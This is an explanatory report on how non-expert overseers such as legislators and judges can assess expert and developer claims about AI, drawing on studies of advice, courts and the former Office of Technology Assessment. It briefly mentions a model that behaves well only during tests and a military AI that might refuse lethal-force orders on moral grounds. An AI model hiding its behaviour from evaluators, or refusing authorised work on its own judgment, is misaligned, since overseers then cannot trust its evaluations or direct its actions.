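Experts also disagree about the same work, which is a reason besides workload to doubt a single expert verdict. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS had two independent committees review about a tenth of submissions. The committees disagreed on 26% of these papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so their judgments were better than chance but not by a wide margin. Because each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers, a disagreement rate of 23% meant that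 about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

Committees judge whether a paper is new and interesting as well as whether it is correct, so these results don't measure how often experts disagree about what is true in AI. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments without a rise in disagreement, so the results don't show that growth has made judgment worse. But NeurIPS has more than doubled in size since 2021, and the later experiment may not describe its reviewing today.

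### Newcomers and discarded methods

The growth of AI research suggests that newcomers do not need many years before they can contribute, as they would if the field's burden of knowledge were very heavy. NeurIPS received 2.3 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2020. If the number of people submitting grew in proportion, at least 56% of those who submitted in 2025 had not submitted in 2020. However, many of them may have already had years of training in mathematics or physics, and the conference rejects about three-quarters of submissions.

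In Cao and Li's sample, the average author had published a first paper 6.7 years earlier. The highest average for any paper was 12 years, which seems low for a field with many senior professors, so the data may miss the early work of older researchers. More recent papers had authors with longer careers. The work might have come to require more experience, but the average career would also lengthen if the people who joined during the boom stayed.

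AI researchers may also be replacing what they know faster than they add to it. BERT displaced earlier models that read text in sequence, so people who had mastered those models had to learn a different design. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* invites work that does not fit existing categories, citing how quickly the field is changing. NeurIPS (2026) has also scheduled a full-day primer for December 7 on technical ideas behind many papers from the past year. The organizers evidently think that people in the field need to catch up and that a day is enough to be useful. An outsider would need much longer, since the primer is for people who already know the basics.

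Citation speed may be weaker evidence of turnover than it appears. Li and colleagues found that, among papers with at least 25 citations, the average time to reach that number fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. But a 2022 paper can only be in this group if it collected its citations quickly, while a 2002 paper had two decades to do so, which would shorten the average even if nothing else had changed. The number of papers that can cite earlier work has also grown enormously.

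Some of the publication dates are also misleading. One vision paper reached 25 citations a day after its official publication, presumably because people had already been reading an earlier version online. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, published in 2014, is dated 2017 and listed as reaching 25 citations in 17 days.

Citation speed, even if measured accurately, would show how fast researchers adopt new ideas but not how fast they abandon old ones. The age of influential papers is more informative. Li and colleagues listed the five most-cited papers in each of five subfields, and only two of the 25 came out before 2015. Recent papers have an advantage, because so many of the papers that could cite them are also recent. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the most-cited of the 25, introduced the *transformer*, the design behind BERT and most of today's large language models. Someone who learned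 in 2017 how transformers work would still find that knowledge useful, even though much of what people did with them then is out of date.

### Whether turnover matters more than depth

Suppose that reaching the frontier of a field takes *T* years of study, and that each year a share *r* of this knowledge goes out of date and the same amount of new material replaces it. Staying current then takes *rT* years of study every year. A deep, slow field with *T* = 5 and *r* = 5% and a shallow, fast field with *T* = 1 and *r* = 25% both require three months of study a year.

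If an overseer studies once and then spends four years in office, they end the term with 81% of current knowledge in the deep field and 32% in the shallow field. The shallow field is easier to enter, but knowledge of it goes out of date faster. Researchers can do much of their relearning as they work, while a legislator or company director has to find time for it among other duties.

These values are only illustrations, and the citation data are too crude to supply real ones. AI is probably closer to the shallow, fast field than most sciences are, because its measured narrowing is small, many newcomers join, and prominent methods have changed several times in a decade. *r* may also be rising, since METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. Turnover is therefore likely to be a greater problem than depth for most generalist overseers of AI. Safety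 evidence may be an exception, because it turns over and is also divided among specialists who cannot easily check each other.

Some of the knowledge an overseer needs lasts much longer. METR's objection to the answer scale in Anthropic's staff survey came from knowing how surveys mislead, and it would also apply to a survey about a model ten years from now. The effect of allowing ten attempts instead of one will not change with the next model either. An overseer could learn such things once and keep up with new methods through regular briefings, but would still have to rely on a specialist to judge what a pattern of activity inside a model means.

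## How a non-expert can judge an expert's claim

An overseer who relies on a specialist still has to decide whether to believe them. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when people can learn from someone who knows more than they do. Their reasoning about voters also applies to a legislator or company director who acts on someone else's advice. By their definition, a person is competent to make a choice if they would make the same one with more information. An overseer can be competent without understanding the research if understanding it would not have changed the decision.

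### When advice is worth following

Lupia's *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) gives a mathematical model in which a speaker, who may lie, tells a listener that an option is better or worse than the alternative. The listener is unsure whether the option is better (probability *b*), whether the speaker shares their interests (*c*) and whether the speaker knows which option is better (*k*). If the listener acts on the advice, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth when the two share interests and lies when their interests conflict. The listener can therefore learn something only if *c* is more than one-half and *k* is more than zero.

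To see where the one-half comes from, suppose the speaker certainly knows the answer. The speaker then says "better" with probability *c* if the option is better, and with probability 1 − *c* if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the option is better once the listener has heard this is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)(1 − c))

If *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.7, the answer is 0.7, so the advice has helped. If *c* is 0.5, the answer is *b*, and the listener has learned nothing. A listener who distrusts the speaker gains nothing by doing the opposite of what they advise if the speaker expects this, because the speaker would then switch messages.

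Institutions can make up for a lack of shared interests. Lupia considers verification, penalties for lying, and costly effort, meaning that the speaker must give something up to make a claim. Verification and penalties give a speaker with opposed interests a reason to tell the truth. Costly effort shows that the speaker cares about the decision, but this is of little use with an AI developer, because the overseer already knows it wants to release its model. The overseer learns more when the burden falls mainly on developers whose claims are false, as with a promise to pay for any damage the model causes.

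Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails". Hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether the adviser earned money when the listener was right or when the listener was wrong. In some trials, the experimenters added penalties, costs or a chance of verification. Lupia concludes from this and other work that people can choose competently without knowing the details. For example, in an exit poll on five rival proposals for insurance reform in California, he found that poorly informed voters could use endorsements to vote much like well-informed voters.

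Listeners can be misled because they act on their beliefs about a speaker, which may be wrong. In a survey of 1,464 people, interviewers told some respondents that the talk-show host Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue supported or opposed spending on prisons. A host had less influence on respondents who thought he knew little or who usually disagreed with him. Someone who wrongly thought a host was knowledgeable would still have followed him.

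### What a check is worth

Suppose that a developer says its new model is safe, and that an overseer already thought this was true with probability 0.8. A developer with a safe model always makes the claim. One with an unsafe model makes it 90% of the time. After hearing the claim, the overseer should put the probability that it is true at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

The overseer has learned almost nothing, because they would probably have heard the same claim either way. Now suppose that checks and penalties cut the rate of false claims from 90% to 20%. The probability becomes

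0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The overseer knows no more about AI than before, but the share of false claims they hear falls from 18% to about 5%. This is the best argument for generalist oversight, since a legislature can impose checks and penalties without understanding the models.

Somebody still has to be able to recognize a false claim. Lupia's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that verification sometimes gives the listener the truth in place of the speaker's message, so the verifier is never wrong. To cut false claims from 90% to 20% by verification alone, a real checker would have to catch 78% of them. If the checker catches none, the overseer's confidence should stay at 82%. An overseer who believes the check works will instead be 95% confident, and so will be more misled than with no check at all.

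Strictness helps only if the checker can tell true claims from false ones. If a checker rejects 78% of claims regardless of whether they are true, the claims that get through are just as likely to be false as they were before the check.

Whether a penalty deters lying also depends on how often regulators catch false claims. If a company would gain $100 million from a false claim and regulators catch half of such claims, a fine of more than $200 million makes lying unprofitable. If they catch 5%, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. Even a large enough fine deters only lies, and a developer may sincerely believe that an unsafe model is safe. If half of the false claims in the example were honest mistakes, stopping every lie would still leave a false-claim rate of 45%, and the overseer's confidence could rise only to 0.90. To raise it further, the overseer would need someone who could find mistakes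 the developer missed.

### Choosing between experts

If two specialists disagree about a model, the overseer has to decide which to trust. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could do this reasonably without becoming an expert, and considers five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the overseer can look at | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether each expert answers the other's objections | A practiced debater can seem better informed |
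| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | They may all rely on the same source |
| Credentials | Training, posts and ratings by other experts | The people who award them may share the expert's mistakes |
| Interests | Who pays the expert and who gains from the claim | A whole field may have the same interest |
| Track record | Whether the expert's earlier claims came true | Events may have tested very few of them |

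An outsider usually can't tell whether the technical steps of an argument are correct, but they can notice when one expert has a reply to every objection and the other never does. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, since coached witnesses can produce those too.

Counting experts is risky because some may only be repeating others, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why that matters. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each approves 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. An overseer who starts out 80% confident that a model is safe puts the odds at 4 to 1. Each approval triples the odds, so one raises them to 12 to 1 (92%) and two raise them to 36 to 1 (97%). But if the second reviewer just endorses 80% of whatever the first approves, safe or not, the second approval is equally likely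 for safe and unsafe models. The odds then stay at 12 to 1, no matter how many more reviewers like this are added.

The overseer should find out how each expert reached their conclusion. If two auditors both analyzed the developer's own test results, a flaw in the test could mislead them both, even if they worked independently. Checking for this takes little technical knowledge, since the overseer can ask each auditor where the data came from.

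In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that judging a claim by how many experts support it is often a bad idea, but he thinks Goldman's argument against it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Followers do provide evidence in at least one common situation. People choose whom to follow, and if good researchers tend to follow colleagues with good records, the size of someone's following is some evidence of their reliability. An overseer who already knows the person's record learns less from it.

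A non-expert can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference, but a non-expert would still be right to treat a favorable company study with more caution. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole discipline, such as a habit of exaggerating the strength of its evidence to attract funding. Consulting more experts from that discipline, or ones with better credentials, would not help in that case.

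He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only a specialist can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. An overseer could likewise ask a developer to predict what its next model will be able to do, then compare the prediction with the result.

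A good record is much less informative about rare disasters. Suppose that each unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer that released 20 unsafe models would still have an 82% chance of a perfect record. If the overseer at first thought it equally likely that all 20 were safe or all 20 were unsafe, a perfect record would raise the probability that they were safe from 50% to only 55%.

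*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that a novice has little hope of settling a technical dispute personally, because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage, but it is more pessimistic than he is and argues for giving up on the problem. Goldman's novice can only choose between the opinions on offer, whereas overseers can often order a new test, bring in another expert or postpone the decision. They should use these options when the available evidence does not favor either side.

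### Learning to question specialists

Unlike the novice in Goldman's account, an overseer can learn part of a specialty. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans define *interactional expertise* as knowing a specialty's language well enough to ask its practitioners good questions, without being able to do their work. Collins acquired it by spending decades among physicists looking for gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, nine of these physicists compared his answers to technical questions with a colleague's. Seven could not tell which were which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

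An official who knew AI evaluation well could ask the questions an evaluator would ask about a failed hacking test, and tell a real answer from an evasion. They would also know which specialist to call when an answer sounded wrong.

But people gain interactional expertise by talking to practitioners, and they are likely to pick up the field's assumptions along with its vocabulary. If all the practitioners share an error, the fluent outsider will probably share it too. Fluency would not reveal faked data either, since detecting it may require repeating the experiment. If most practitioners work for a few companies, talking to them also creates a risk of capture. AI changes so quickly that officials have to keep talking to them, which adds to that risk.

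### Fire alarms and rival parties

An overseer can also leave much of the search for problems to other people. In 1984, McCubbins and another political scientist, Thomas Schwartz, compared two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In the first, which they called *police patrols*, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work for violations. In the second, *fire alarms*, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer fire alarms, because with patrols they would spend much of their time on conduct that bothers nobody.

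Fire-alarm oversight requires less knowledge from the overseer because the people affected find the problem or hire someone who can. But they first have to notice that something is wrong. A customer can spot a false charge on a bill, while nobody outside an AI company may be able to see that its model behaves well only during tests. The company's staff might notice, but they would have to report their own employer. If the harm is a catastrophe, an alarm raised afterward is too late to prevent it.

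Patrols can find a danger before it hurts anyone, but the inspectors must know what to look for. And if they examine a random 5% of safety claims, they have only a 5% chance of catching any particular false one, even if they never make a mistake.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who gets information only from people with a stake in the decision, who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose developers have scored their models for safety from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly, and can keep the results secret. If an overseer assumes that a secret score is about 50, every developer with more than 50 will publish. The remaining secret scores now average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes, and so on until only a score of zero is worth hiding.

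An overseer can learn all the scores by assuming the worst about any score a developer withholds. The overseer does need to know which end of the scale is good and that the developers ran the test, since otherwise silence might mean only that there was no score.

Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition among informed parties can help a less sophisticated decision-maker. If the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, an informed party who prefers the right choice has a reason to produce the missing evidence. Trials rely partly on this idea, and researchers have tested it by having AI systems argue before a human judge.

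Relying on rival experts to correct each other fails when the rivals want the decision-maker to make the same mistake. Two AI companies may compete for customers, yet both prefer that legislators not learn that a standard safety test is unreliable. The method also fails if only one side has the evidence, as is often true of an unreleased model. Real parties, unlike those in Milgrom and Roberts's model, can also make claims that the decision-maker cannot verify.

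### Juries and complex evidence

Courts provide evidence on how well people without technical training judge experts, because judges and jurors regularly decide between conflicting ones. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor et al., 2005) examined more than 300 serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Before the jury returned its verdict, the judge recorded the verdict they would have given. The two agreed in 75% of trials, close to the 78% that Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had found in a much larger study of trials in the 1950s. However, judges and juries both usually favored conviction, so they would have agreed about 61% of the time by chance.

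Judges and jurors also rated how complex the evidence was, which makes it possible to check whether they diverged in harder cases.

| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, using judges' ratings | Agreement, using jurors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 trials (76%) | 38 of 45 trials (84%) |
| Medium | 84 of 104 trials (81%) | 161 of 214 trials (75%) |
| High | 7 of 13 trials (54%) | 13 of 16 trials (81%) |

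The 54% figure is the only sign of a problem, and it comes from just 13 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that complexity explains little of the disagreement between judges and juries. They seem to have disagreed mainly because juries required stronger evidence than judges did to convict.

These results suggest that jurors follow the evidence in ordinary criminal trials about as well as judges do. They are less informative about specialized evidence, since judges and jurors each rated fewer than a tenth of the trials as highly complex. Agreement also doesn't prove that either was right. Judges usually aren't experts in DNA analysis, so a mistaken forensic witness could persuade both judge and jury.

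### Judges and economic evidence

Antitrust cases, which concern mergers, monopolies and price-fixing, are a harder test for generalists. The judge often has to choose between economists' rival statistical models of how a merger would affect prices. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, examined 714 American antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They classed a decision as complex if the opinion contained any of 14 terms, such as "econometrics", "regression" or "economist". They treated an appeal as a sign that the judge might have made a mistake, because the parties had usually hired economists who could spot one.

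Parties appealed 50.5% of the complex decisions and 26.2% of the simple ones. After adjusting for the year, the type of case and other differences, Baye and Wright estimate the gap in appeal rates at 11 to 17 percentage points. Higher courts reversed 27.7% of the complex decisions they reviewed and 18.6% of the simple ones. These rates mean that higher courts reversed about 14% of all complex decisions and 5% of simple ones. Generalists thus seem to do worse on complex evidence, though most of their decisions stood.

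The unadjusted gap between complex and simple cases exaggerates the difficulty for generalists because the sample includes 73 decisions by administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission, who specialize in the agency's cases. Most of these decisions were complex, and parties appealed 92% of them. Baye and Wright's totals imply that in the ordinary federal courts, parties appealed 33% to 37% of complex decisions and about 24% or 25% of simple ones.

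Appeals are also an imperfect measure of error. Companies are more likely to appeal when a lot of money is at stake, which is also when they are most likely to hire economists. In a survey of 42 antitrust economists that Baye and Wright cite, only 24% thought judges "usually" understood the economic issues in a case.

Some of the judges had attended a basic economics course run by the Law and Economics Center, now at George Mason University. Parties appealed 22.7% of these judges' decisions, compared with 35.5% of other judges' decisions. Baye and Wright found a benefit from training in simple cases but not in complex ones. In simple cases, training was associated with an appeal rate about 10 percentage points lower, though this result was only marginally significant after most of the adjustments. They also found no clear benefit from having decided more antitrust cases, although many of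 the judges had little or no such experience.

### How training changed rulings

The course taught judges to avoid mistakes, but it also had other effects. By the early 1990s, almost half of working federal judges had attended it, usually for about two weeks at a beachside hotel. Businesses and conservative foundations provided much of the funding. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) examined whether the course changed how judges ruled, using about 200,000 decisions by federal appeals judges and about a million criminal sentences.

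Judges who choose to take an economics course may already differ from those who don't, so Ash and colleagues compared how each judge's decisions changed after the course with changes among judges who attended in other years. For much of its history, the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so the exact year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also generally assign cases at random, so differences in the cases judges received after the course are unlikely to explain changes in their decisions.

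After attending the course, appeals judges voted against federal labor and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, although the course had not emphasized criminal law. The roughly 100 antitrust cases were too few to tell whether rulings in that field changed.

The results for the agencies are uncertain. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already becoming more likely to vote against the agencies before they attended the course, so it may have attracted some judges whose views were changing anyway. The comparison also covers only the first few years after attendance.

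Judges' written opinions help explain why the training might not have helped in Baye and Wright's complex cases. Ash and colleagues found that judges who attended the course began to use more of the language of economics but no more of the language of statistics, although Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, thanked the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". The judges seem to have learned how economists think about policy, which would not be enough to find a flaw in an expert's regression.

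The rulings didn't necessarily get worse, and the judges may have come to see real costs they had overlooked. But the rulings on labor and environmental agencies moved in a direction that many of the businesses paying for the course would have welcomed. Lupia's conditions therefore apply to an overseer's teachers as well as advisers. AI companies' briefings to Congress could likewise be accurate and still favor the companies through the choice of topics.

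### Screening and appointing experts

American courts also screen experts before a jury hears them. Goldman describes how, from 1923, the governing test was whether an expert's method had gained "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made acceptance one of several factors a federal judge should consider, along with whether the method can be tested, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other scientists have reviewed it.

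General acceptance and peer review give the judge other experts' opinions, so they do little to protect against a mistake the whole field shares. Testing and error rates could expose such a mistake, but only if the judge understands them well enough to notice when a test was too easy. Generalist judges therefore need to learn something about scientific methods in general to apply *Daubert* well.

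Federal judges can also appoint their own expert. This avoids the problem of each side paying its own witnesses, but the judge still has to choose someone, and hearing from only one expert may hide disagreement within the field. An appointed economist could be particularly useful for explaining why two statistical models reach different answers. But no judge used a court-appointed expert in the cases Baye and Wright studied. The appeal rates in those cases therefore reflect how generalists do when the opposing sides supply all the experts, and judges with neutral help might do better.

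## Legislatures and their sources of technical advice

In court, each side brings its own experts and the judge chooses between them, but nobody makes sure that a legislator hears both sides before voting on an AI law. What a member of the US Congress learns about AI depends on their aides, Congress's research agencies, and the fellows, witnesses and lobbyists they happen to meet.

### How advice reaches a member of Congress

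The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the number of congressional aides at 12,000 and their average age at 27. That is about 22 aides for each of the 535 members, but they cover every subject, and many answer constituents' letters or manage a member's schedule. Committee aides can specialize more than aides in a member's office because a committee deals with fewer subjects.

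Aides can turn to the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions and summarizes bills. It tried using AI to reduce its backlog of summaries, but fewer than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). In June 2026 the service's director asked for $1.6 million, partly to hire staff who specialize in AI.

Two outside programs, TechCongress and Horizon, also place technologists in congressional offices, usually at no cost to the member. Transformer reports complaints that such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Another program, for senior policymakers, includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These trips raise the same concern as the business-funded economics course for judges.

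Hearings let members question company executives in public, but each House member usually gets only five minutes. Aides write many of the questions, so a member may not know how to follow up on an evasive answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some aides now use chatbots to prepare questions and draft amendments. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, time stamp included, into the public record of the annual defense bill.

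Only some of the questions members ask about AI are technical. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable where one member asked whether using someone's likeness in AI-generated pornography should be illegal. Another worried that a military AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. The first question is mainly about what the law should forbid, which is a legislator's job to decide. The second depends on how developers train and test their models, so a legislator would need help with it.

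Lobbyists are much easier to find than independent advisers. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress. Eleven large technology companies and their trade groups spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year, 10% more than a year earlier. Much of this lobbying was about subjects other than AI. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts lobbying on AI at a record $130 million in 2025.

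Lobbying spending has kept rising. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Figures from different trackers don't always match. The Project On Government Oversight's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same companies total $4.4 million.

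The companies also offer Congress draft laws. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), by Kate Kohn, describes one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A legislator can judge without any training whether 50 is the right number, but "imminent" is harder to assess. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, months might pass before anyone fell ill, so a regulator might be unable to prove in time that the danger was imminent. Someone who tests models for a living could point this out before the vote.

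Legislators have many AI proposals to check. The Project On Government Oversight cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half meant to reduce harms. Transformer reports 1,346 bills in 48 states this year, an average of 28 per state. Few bills reach a vote, so a state legislator can ignore most of them, but someone first has to work out which ones matter.

### How well informed legislators feel

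*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 500 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships, conducted in 2022 and again in 2023. Of these officials, 52% said they would feel inadequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would feel adequately informed. Most also thought they were unlikely to make such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject. Members of Congress have more staff and more reason to learn than these local officials do.

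National legislators in Britain were no more confident. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% of members of Parliament felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that, in a poll of just over 100 members, only 6% believed existing regulators had the necessary skills.

These surveys measure confidence, which can be a poor guide to knowledge. A member who has read a little about AI may feel better informed than one who has read enough to see how much is uncertain. Members who feel ignorant may still be competent to vote by Lupia and McCubbins's definition, if learning more would not change their votes. But the survey answers suggest that many legislators would have trouble telling whether a lobbyist's explanation had left something out.

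### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had a similar problem in the 1960s, when federal spending on research was climbing and the committees overseeing it relied on expert witnesses from the executive agencies that would spend the money. Kohn recounts that Representative Charles Mosher, a Republican, complained that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". He and Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, spent years building support for an office that would do *technology assessment*, nonpartisan analysis of a technology and its effects, written for a legislature. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972.

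A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether to approve it. The staff put together a panel of experts and stakeholders who disagreed with each other, and used its advice to write a report. The committee received the full report, and all members of Congress could get a summary.

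OTA's reports set out options without recommending any. A report on releasing AI models, for example, might have compared a licensing system with a law that made developers pay for damage, and explained what each would cost and what officials would have to measure. Members would then have chosen according to how much risk they thought the public should bear. This left the political decision to elected officials, although the staff still had some influence because they chose which options to include.

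The Office of Technology Assessment took years to earn both parties' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), by Erica Goldman, recounts that by 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over. Board members also had their own aides working inside the office.

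The board responded by giving up its role in hiring and in choosing the panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, deliberately stayed out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA refused. Four years later, the Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline. OTA could resist pressure from the executive branch because it worked for Congress and members of both parties had a say in running it.

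Transformer reports that OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or about 33 a year. When it closed in 1995, it cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. If it was still producing reports at its average rate, each one cost roughly $670,000 in 1995 dollars. That is expensive for a document few people read, but a report that prevented one mistake in a large federal program could have saved far more than it cost.

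### Why OTA closed

The usual explanation for OTA's closure is political. Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, closed OTA the next year. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that conservatives resented OTA because it gave lawmakers a source of information besides industry. This may be true of some conservatives, but it does not explain why Congress closed OTA and kept the much larger Congressional Research Service.

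OTA's full assessments often took a year or two, so a committee could vote before the report arrived. A faster office would have been more useful, but OTA also gave quicker advice during these long studies, so more speed would probably have solved only part of the problem.

Erica Goldman blames a lack of demand, arguing that too few members ever used OTA. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that scientific advice influences decisions only if it is *credible* (the science is sound), *legitimate* (people on different sides consider the process fair) and *salient* (it is relevant to a decision that someone is about to make). In her view, OTA became credible and legitimate but never salient.

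The three explanations overlap. A report that arrives after the vote is not salient, however good it is. The way OTA took requests also made it more vulnerable to party politics. It worked mainly for committee chairs, who in the House had all been Democrats for 40 years. Few of the Republicans who took over in 1995 had been able to order a study themselves, so they would have lost little by closing OTA. Lack of demand helps explain why so few members defended OTA, though not why someone wanted to close it.

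It is also hard to prove that OTA's advice changed laws. In 1983 it reported that there was little scientific evidence for using polygraphs to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them. The report probably helped, but labor unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for a ban. In the missile defense paper that the Pentagon disliked, OTA doubted that weapons in space could provide a near-perfect shield, but Congress kept funding the program for years.

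### The partial replacement and the 2026 bill

Some of OTA's work now falls to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but no full substitute for OTA. Unlike OTA, the team is not run by a board of legislators. This protects it from the kind of trouble OTA had in 1977, but fewer members of Congress feel responsible for it or get into the habit of using it.

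Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to bring OTA back. A 2019–2020 bill would have let any member request a study, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022) shows that 32 Democrats and no Republicans sponsored another bill in 2022, which died in committee. A Democrat and a Republican introduced a Senate version in 2023, listed in LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), but it did not become law either.

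On October 29, 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced the latest attempt, H.R. 10946, which would create a Congressional Office of Technology. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reported on November 2 that Congress had about two months left to pass the bill. Otherwise, it will lapse when the term ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

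The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. This should make its advice more salient, because an aide could ask about an amendment and hear back before the vote. But Cash, Clark and colleagues found that, among salience, credibility and legitimacy, "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". OTA's credibility and legitimacy came partly from panels of people who disagreed, and two weeks is too short to convene such a panel, hear it out and review a report. The office could answer quickly and still be credible and legitimate if it did long studies of subjects such as safety testing and used them to answer urgent questions. Its answers on subjects it had never studied would deserve less trust.

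Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. This suits a field in which knowledge quickly goes out of date. If a quarter of that knowledge becomes outdated each year, as in the earlier illustration, an expert who stopped studying on arrival would still have about 75% of current knowledge after a year. However, a year is a short time to learn how Congress works, and someone who expects to return to an AI company has a reason not to offend it. Permanent staff would have to choose the visitors carefully and check their work.

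The bill does not specify a budget. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, while OTA's last budget would be worth $45 million today. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and expenses, $6 million would pay for 24 people. They could answer questions and commission some outside work, but not cover AI, biotechnology and energy in as much depth as OTA did.

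*Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), published by Rep. Don Beyer, shows why even technically minded members want the office. Representative Sean Casten says he can evaluate energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or genetic engineering. Among the other sponsors, Bill Foster is a physicist and Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI. If Erica Goldman is right, the office will need regular requests from members who are much less interested in technology than these sponsors.

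In testimony to a House panel, Wilson (2026) made a smaller proposal, for a six-person office that would train members and staff to use AI and offer them practical help. The office might save aides time, but it would not give Congress anyone to assess a developer's safety claims.

### Parliamentary offices in Germany and Britain

Germany has had its own version of OTA since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it for the Bundestag (the federal parliament), and a parliamentary committee chooses its topics. About six months after the launch of ChatGPT, the office published a study of generative AI that Transformer describes as one of the first by any parliamentary office. A standing office can evidently react to a new technology much faster than OTA usually did, partly because it doesn't have to find money and staff first. We can't infer from the study's speed whether it changed how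 any member of the Bundestag voted.

The British Parliament has had an Office of Science and Technology since 1989. It is known for short briefings, often about four pages long, which outside experts review before publication. A busy member is more likely to read one of these than a full OTA report. But more than 30 years after the office opened, only 23% of British legislators told Appraise that they understood AI's implications. The poll shows that a parliament can have a source of neutral advice and still have many members who feel uninformed. It doesn't show that the office failed, because members might have felt even less informed without it.

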